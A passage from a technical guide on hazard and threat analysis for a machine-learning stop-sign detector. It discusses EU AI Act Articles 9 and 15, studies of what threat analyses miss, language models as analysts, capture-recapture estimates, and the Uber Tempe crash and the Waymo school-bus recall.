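The machinery row is new. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. In aviation, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components.

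Articles 9 and 15, on risk management and on robustness and security, will therefore not bind the stop-sign team directly. According to the amendment's recitals, corresponding requirements are expected to be added to the laws in Section B "in due course". The team would be sensible to keep a record that could meet those requirements, because rebuilding the reasoning years later would be much harder.

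The provider's statement of purpose has legal consequences. Under the amendment's recitals, an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience or better performance. An assessor should compare the stated purpose with the hazard analysis. If the analysis relies on the component to prevent a collision, the provider will find it hard to defend calling it a convenience feature.

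Retraining may also bring an older product under the Act. A high-risk system whose type was on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The recital on this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so a provider should record what changed with each new set of weights and why it considered the change minor.

### What Articles 9 and 15 ask for

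Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify, then estimate, known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them (Springlex, *Article 9 Risk management system*), judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Article 9 doesn't require a trace matrix, but a matrix is probably the easiest way to show which measure addresses which risk.

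A record that satisfies the car standards could still fall short of Article 9. ISO/PAS 8800 limits harm to physical injury and damage to health, while Article 9 includes fundamental rights. An Article 9 record would need a row for recovery of the training photographs (T-8), which can violate people's privacy but doesn't belong in the car's safety record. The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A sticker attack has no known probability, so the provider should enter the feasibility rating instead and explain the substitution.

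Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article also lists attacks specific to AI, in a passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Most of the threats to the stop-sign detector fit that list:

| Attack in Article 15 | Threat to the detector |
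|---|---|
| manipulating the training data | T-3: poisoned photographs or labels; T-4: backdoor |
| manipulating pre-trained components | T-5: tampered base network |
| inputs designed to cause a mistake | T-1: stickers; T-2: fake sign |
| attacks on confidentiality | T-7: copied detector; T-8: recovered photographs |

A flood of false detections (T-6) fits less well, because it can cause a delay without a mistake. Article 15 still covers it through a separate requirement for resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance.

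The provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks "where appropriate", but the article sets no numerical threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether finding the sign on 95% of approaches, as R-1 requires, is good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to help people developing standards and benchmarks for them.

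Checklists don't fill this gap. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions about whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy and limits and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider whose detector failed in thick fog could answer yes to both. The assessor still has to read the results and compare them with what the product needs.

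Harmonised European standards are meant to make compliance easier to show, because the Act presumes that a system conforming to one meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest. So for now, providers preparing for Articles 9 and 15 have to make their own case that their systems comply.

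The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements into existing risk and quality systems. This matters most to medical device manufacturers, who could add the AI risks to their ISO 14971 file instead of keeping a separate one.

### The documents an assessor will ask for

The middle column lists standards, which are voluntary unless something else makes them mandatory. The last column lists binding law. The AI Act entries in that column apply to high-risk systems from the dates above. R155 is the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity.

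| Document | Standard | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system, its purpose, boundary and operating conditions | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Article 11 (technical documentation) |
| Hazard analysis and risk ratings | ISO 26262, ISO 21448; ISO 14971 for medical devices | AI Act, Article 9 |
| Assets, threats and their risk ratings | ISO/SAE 21434 | R155 for cars; AI Act, Article 9 |
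| Known insufficiencies and triggering conditions | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Article 9, as foreseeable risks |
| Requirements with trace links and justifications | ISO/PAS 8800 | no explicit duty, but Article 9 requires measures that address the identified risks |
| Data requirements and an analysis of weaknesses in the data | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Article 10 (data quality) |
| Measures against poisoning, evasion and loss of confidentiality | ISO/SAE 21434 | AI Act, Article 15 |
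| Test reports with pass criteria | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 |
| Accuracy figures and known limits | ISO/PAS 8800, for the car's designers | AI Act, Article 15, for the system's users |
| Safety case | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 | none in the AI Act |
| Plan for monitoring in use, and its results | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 |

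## What analyses miss, and when to repeat them

The stop-sign team could give an assessor every document in that table and still have overlooked a hazard, which would then have no row in the trace matrix. To judge how complete its lists are, the team needs some idea of how much analysts usually miss.

### How much people overlook

The most detailed figures come from an experiment with STRIDE, reported in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. Over three consecutive years of a course, 57 master's students in 14 teams analysed an online newspaper system. After three lectures and a four-hour lab session, each team had about ten days to finish its list of threats. The third year's teams first added login and access controls to the system.

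The researchers scored the lists against the threat trees that Microsoft publishes for STRIDE. They first decided which threats in the trees applied to the system, and counted about 60 for each team in the first two years.

| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |
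| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Most of the threats the student teams reported were correct, but the teams missed about two thirds of those they could have reported. They overlooked more threats in denial of service than in any other category. For repudiation, they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones, mostly because they described attacks too vaguely or misread the stated assumptions.

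Teams' results varied widely around the averages. Three teams that analysed the same part of the system, the part readers and advertisers use, found 15, 38 and 53 threats. The team that found 53 missed only two but also reported 15 wrong ones, the most of any team. The median team in the first two years found only about a quarter of the applicable threats.

An analyst's belief that a list of threats is complete is poor evidence that it is. The students rated the search for threats as only moderately difficult, and when the researchers discussed the results with them at the exams, they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats, though teams that rated the search as harder tended to.

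These were students, and the system contained no machine learning, so the percentages don't apply directly to the stop-sign team. A threat missing from the threat trees couldn't count as overlooked, so the teams' real coverage may have been lower than their scores. But trivial threats in the trees counted as much as serious ones, so a team that skipped only trivial threats would have scored worse than it deserved.

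Other experiments tell us less about what analyses miss. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analysing a diagram element by element with analysing it interaction by interaction. It measured productivity and the share of reported threats that were correct, but not the share of threats that participants overlooked, so a team can't use it to choose the variant that misses fewer threats. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that STPA led to a wider range of safety requirements than FMEA, which favours STPA, but an analysis that produces a wider range can still miss many hazards.

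A second team should find some of the threats the first one missed. If the median STRIDE team found 26% of the threats and teams worked independently, two teams would find 45% between them and four would find 70%. Scandariato and colleagues looked in the two categories with the most misses for a particular threat that teams kept forgetting and didn't find one, which suggests that different teams missed different threats.

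### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a much longer list than a team of students, and far more quickly. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to do parts of an STPA on an application that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 stakeholder groups, from users to local businesses, and 145 possible losses. The model generated 1,159 hazards from these in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and then merged them into 50 with people supervising.

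The model's list included hazards the researchers say they would not have anticipated, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They present only one worked example and didn't compare the list with an expert's, so the example shows that the model can widen a search but not how many hazards it missed.

Some of the 50 entries also need rewriting. One states that the system lacks a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard under Leveson and Thomas's rule. Another combines trails in sensitive areas, where the harm is to wildlife, with trails in hazardous conditions, which can kill a hiker. A requirement to close some trails during the nesting season could make that whole entry look covered, even if it did nothing to protect hikers.

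Reviewing the hazards takes far longer than generating them with a model. At one minute each, reading 1,159 hazards takes over 19 hours. Merging them first is quicker, but then nobody checks whether a serious hazard was merged into a vague one.

Grofsky (2025) tested AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model with STRIDE and MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. He compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool matched 85.4% of them to an ATT&CK technique.

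None of those three measures shows what share of the real threats an analysis found. Similarity of meaning is a weak substitute because "someone alters the training images" and "someone alters the test images" would probably score as close matches, even though they need different safeguards. A threat can also match an ATT&CK technique but be impossible in the system under analysis. The ThreMoLIA comparison used a better measure because it tested applications with known vulnerabilities.

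Companies are already using AI for threat modelling, before better tests are available. Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, links to an account of how the travel company TUI uses Amazon's AI service to support threat modelling for more than 100 teams. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and will probably do better than these results suggest, but that makes it more tempting to accept their lists of threats without reading them.

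For the stop-sign car, a long list with many errors may still be worth having. If a model suggests 40 extra hazards and only four are real, rejecting the other 36 might take an afternoon, while one missed hazard could kill someone. This holds only if somebody considers each suggestion. An analyst who starts from a well-written list may correct its wording and never look for hazards it missed. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Grofsky tested how analysts behave once they have a generated list.

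It is safest for people to write their own list before looking at the model's. The team should also record why it rejected each suggestion, because a reason such as "the car never drives in snow" may stop being true.

### Estimating what is still missing

Analysts can also use two independent lists to estimate how many hazards nobody has found. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

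Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, its 24 hazards imply a total of 40:

total ≈ 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. One common method gives a 95% interval of about 37 to 50 hazards in total, which means about 1 to 14 remain unfound.

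Even that interval assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find, which real hazards are not. For example, a system might have 60 hazards, 20 obvious and 40 obscure. Each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 20% chance of finding any obscure one. On average each team finds 26, with about 18 in common, so the formula gives a total of 38. The teams have found 34 between them and would conclude that about four are left, when the real number is 26.

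Shared blind spots are a worse problem because the estimate doesn't account for them. If nobody on either team knows that training code makes altered copies of photographs (A-6), hazards from that step can't appear on either list, and the estimate would be 40 whether there were ten such hazards or a hundred. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, which makes 15 unfound hazards a good reason to keep looking and zero only a weak reason to stop.

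The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies the training data and the other studies the brakes, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. Wrong entries also raise the estimate, because two teams rarely make the same mistake. In the example, if three of each team's unshared hazards are wrong, removing them leaves lists of 27 and 21 with 18 in common, and the estimate falls from 40 to about 32.

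Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. "Misses the sign in fog" and "enters the junction without stopping" could count as one hazard or two. If a strict reviewer accepts 15 matches, the formula estimates 48 hazards, nine of them unfound. If a lenient reviewer accepts 20 matches, the estimate falls to 36, with two unfound. The teams should agree on the level of detail before they start, and someone who belongs to neither team should do the matching.

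A language model can act as the second team if neither side sees the other's list. Running the same model twice is much less useful, because both runs share the same training and are likely to miss the same things. The large overlap between their lists would make the combined list look nearly complete.

Field reports let the team check the hazard record without relying on anyone's imagination. The team can take its next 20 near misses and look for each one in the record as it stood beforehand. If five have no matching row, about a quarter of the car's near misses come from hazards the record doesn't list. This check will still miss rare hazards, including some of the deadliest.

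### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was travelling at about 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A car can brake to a stop from that speed on a dry road in about three seconds. But the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict her path correctly.

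One gap was that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to an NTSB finding quoted in Fortune (2019). Crash records would not have helped an analyst find this hazard, because the NTSB report lists no pedestrian injuries at the crash site in ten years. A visit might have helped, because the median had brick paving that looked like a path, although signs prohibited crossing. In a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians on a stretch of about 500 feet with no sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably raised that number.

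A second gap came from a safeguard against false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The car also couldn't use emergency braking just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Hard braking from that moment would not have prevented the crash, but by a rough calculation it could have halved the 39 mph impact speed.

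The stop-sign team faces the same trade-off between braking without reason (H-2) and failing to brake (H-1). Uber's designers reduced H-2 in a way that made H-1 worse, and relied on a human operator to brake when the system didn't.

The operator was watching her phone. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did.

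In a trace matrix, "the operator takes over" would have filled the requirement cell for every hazard the software couldn't handle. To fill the evidence cell, analysts should have asked whether operators really watched the road. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which was reason to review those rows even if the software hadn't changed. The NTSB concluded that the cut increased the demands on the remaining operator and reduced the redundancy that limited the risk of testing.

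After the crash, Uber changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. So engineers could deal with the hazard once they had listed it.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces this to two parts of the software that worked against each other.

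The first part, which keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, had been in place for some time without causing this problem. The second part predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off.

The report doesn't describe Waymo's hazard analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict was missing from the list of hazards or listed with too weak a requirement. STPA is suited to finding it because one of the method's standard questions is what happens if a controller stops an action too soon, in this case holding the car still for the bus.

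Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the installation. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from that period. It filed the recall in December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

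The incidents continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

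The November fix was meant to stop the car from prioritizing other traffic over waiting for the bus. A wrong answer from a remote assistant can also cause the same hazard. A team that closes the row "car passes a stopped school bus" after fixing one cause will have no requirements for the others. Those requirements could include a minimum accuracy for remote assistants or a rule that the car stays stopped if its own cameras still show a stop arm.

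In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

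The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the new inquiry began nearly a year later. At a constant monthly rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen a lot. The hazard clearly remained, but NHTSA has not yet determined why.

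The inquiry may also depend on what counts as good enough. Waymo believed its update made the cars better than human drivers at these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus. A car can therefore beat the human average and still break the law regularly, so the requirement has to specify whether the standard is human performance or compliance with the law.

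### What should reopen an analysis

Earlier safety reasoning became unreliable when Uber removed a person and when Waymo changed a predictor. A written rule could have prompted someone to recheck the record after each change. The table lists events that should prompt the same check for the stop-sign car. In the fourth row, a tool is an outside program or service that a model can use.

| Event | Example | Where to start |
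|---|---|---|
| Retraining | the new detector gives faded signs lower confidence scores | released weights (A-11), confidence scores (A-14) and every test result from the old weights |
| New data source | a second company supplies road photographs | photographs and labels (A-4, A-5), poisoning and backdoors (T-3, T-4), data requirements (D-1 to D-5) |
| New ODD | the car begins to drive in snow | stopping distance and speed (C-1, C-2), performance across conditions (M-2) |
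| New tool access | a language model in the decision module can look up roadworks online | prompt injection (T-9), and a new asset for the web pages it reads |
| New attack class | someone publishes a recipe for stickers that hide signs | the feasibility rating of T-1, and the sticker designs used to test R-1 |
| Near miss | the car stops beyond the line, but nothing is coming | H-1 and all its causes, starting with misplaced signs (FM-5) |

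Changes to people and procedures, such as a smaller team of remote assistants or a new labelling contractor, should also prompt a repeat of the analysis. New attacks are the easiest event to miss because nothing inside the company changes, so someone should be assigned to read updates to the attack catalogues.

After a near miss, the team should also check older driving records for similar incidents. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before the reported one, because the fleet was covering two million miles a week. The stop-sign team could search its field images (A-15) for other approaches where the car stopped late.

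The harder job is finding every row that a change affects. In Waymo's case, looking up "prediction" would have led to rows about prediction, while the dangerous behaviour came from a feature that nobody had edited. A search therefore has to follow the data as well as the names:

1. Mark every row that names the changed item.
2. Follow the trace links from those rows to hazards, requirements and test results.
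3. Follow the data flow from the changed item to everything that uses its output, and mark those rows as well.
4. Look for recorded assumptions that the change makes false.
5. Ask the HAZOP or STPA questions again around the change, because a new hazard has no row to find.

Suppose the team retrains the detector. The first two steps lead from the weights to R-1, R-2, R-4 and R-5 and their test results. The third leads to the object database, whose designers chose its confidence threshold and five-detection rule to suit the old detector. If the new detector misses an object in single frames more often, the count of five keeps restarting and the car may brake too late, even if the average detection rate is higher. The repeated analysis therefore includes UCA-3, the late brake command, although no one has changed the database or the brakes.

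The fourth step works only if the team wrote its assumptions down. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) notes that assumptions strongly influence the scope of an analysis but often get little attention. It helps to label each assumption and link it to the rows that depend on it. If "every stop sign is visible from 80 metres" is linked to H-1, an engineer who adds hilly roads to the ODD can quickly find the problem.

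The record also has to be somewhere engineers will look. Narayan (2026), in *Understanding the Map of Threat Modeling Through the Lens of the TM-BOM*, argues that threat models usually go out of date as soon as someone creates them, partly because they sit in a specialist tool that developers never open. His talk describes TM-BOM, a machine-readable file format that links threats, risks and safeguards. The CycloneDX project planned to release it in late 2026. Buyers could then ask suppliers for threat models in this format, which would help the stop-sign team learn what its network supplier had considered.

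Repeating all five steps after every retraining would be too slow for a team that retrains monthly. The team could rerun the tests each time and repeat the other steps only if the results for any condition, the confidence scores, or the lengths of runs of errors change by more than a set amount. The tests can't detect changes they don't measure, so the team should also schedule a full review, perhaps once a year.

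When a reopened analysis finds a hazard without an adequate safeguard, the quickest response is often to narrow the ODD. Waymo did this twice in 2026. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. After finding that they might enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA recall notice. The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction in 2025, to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses.
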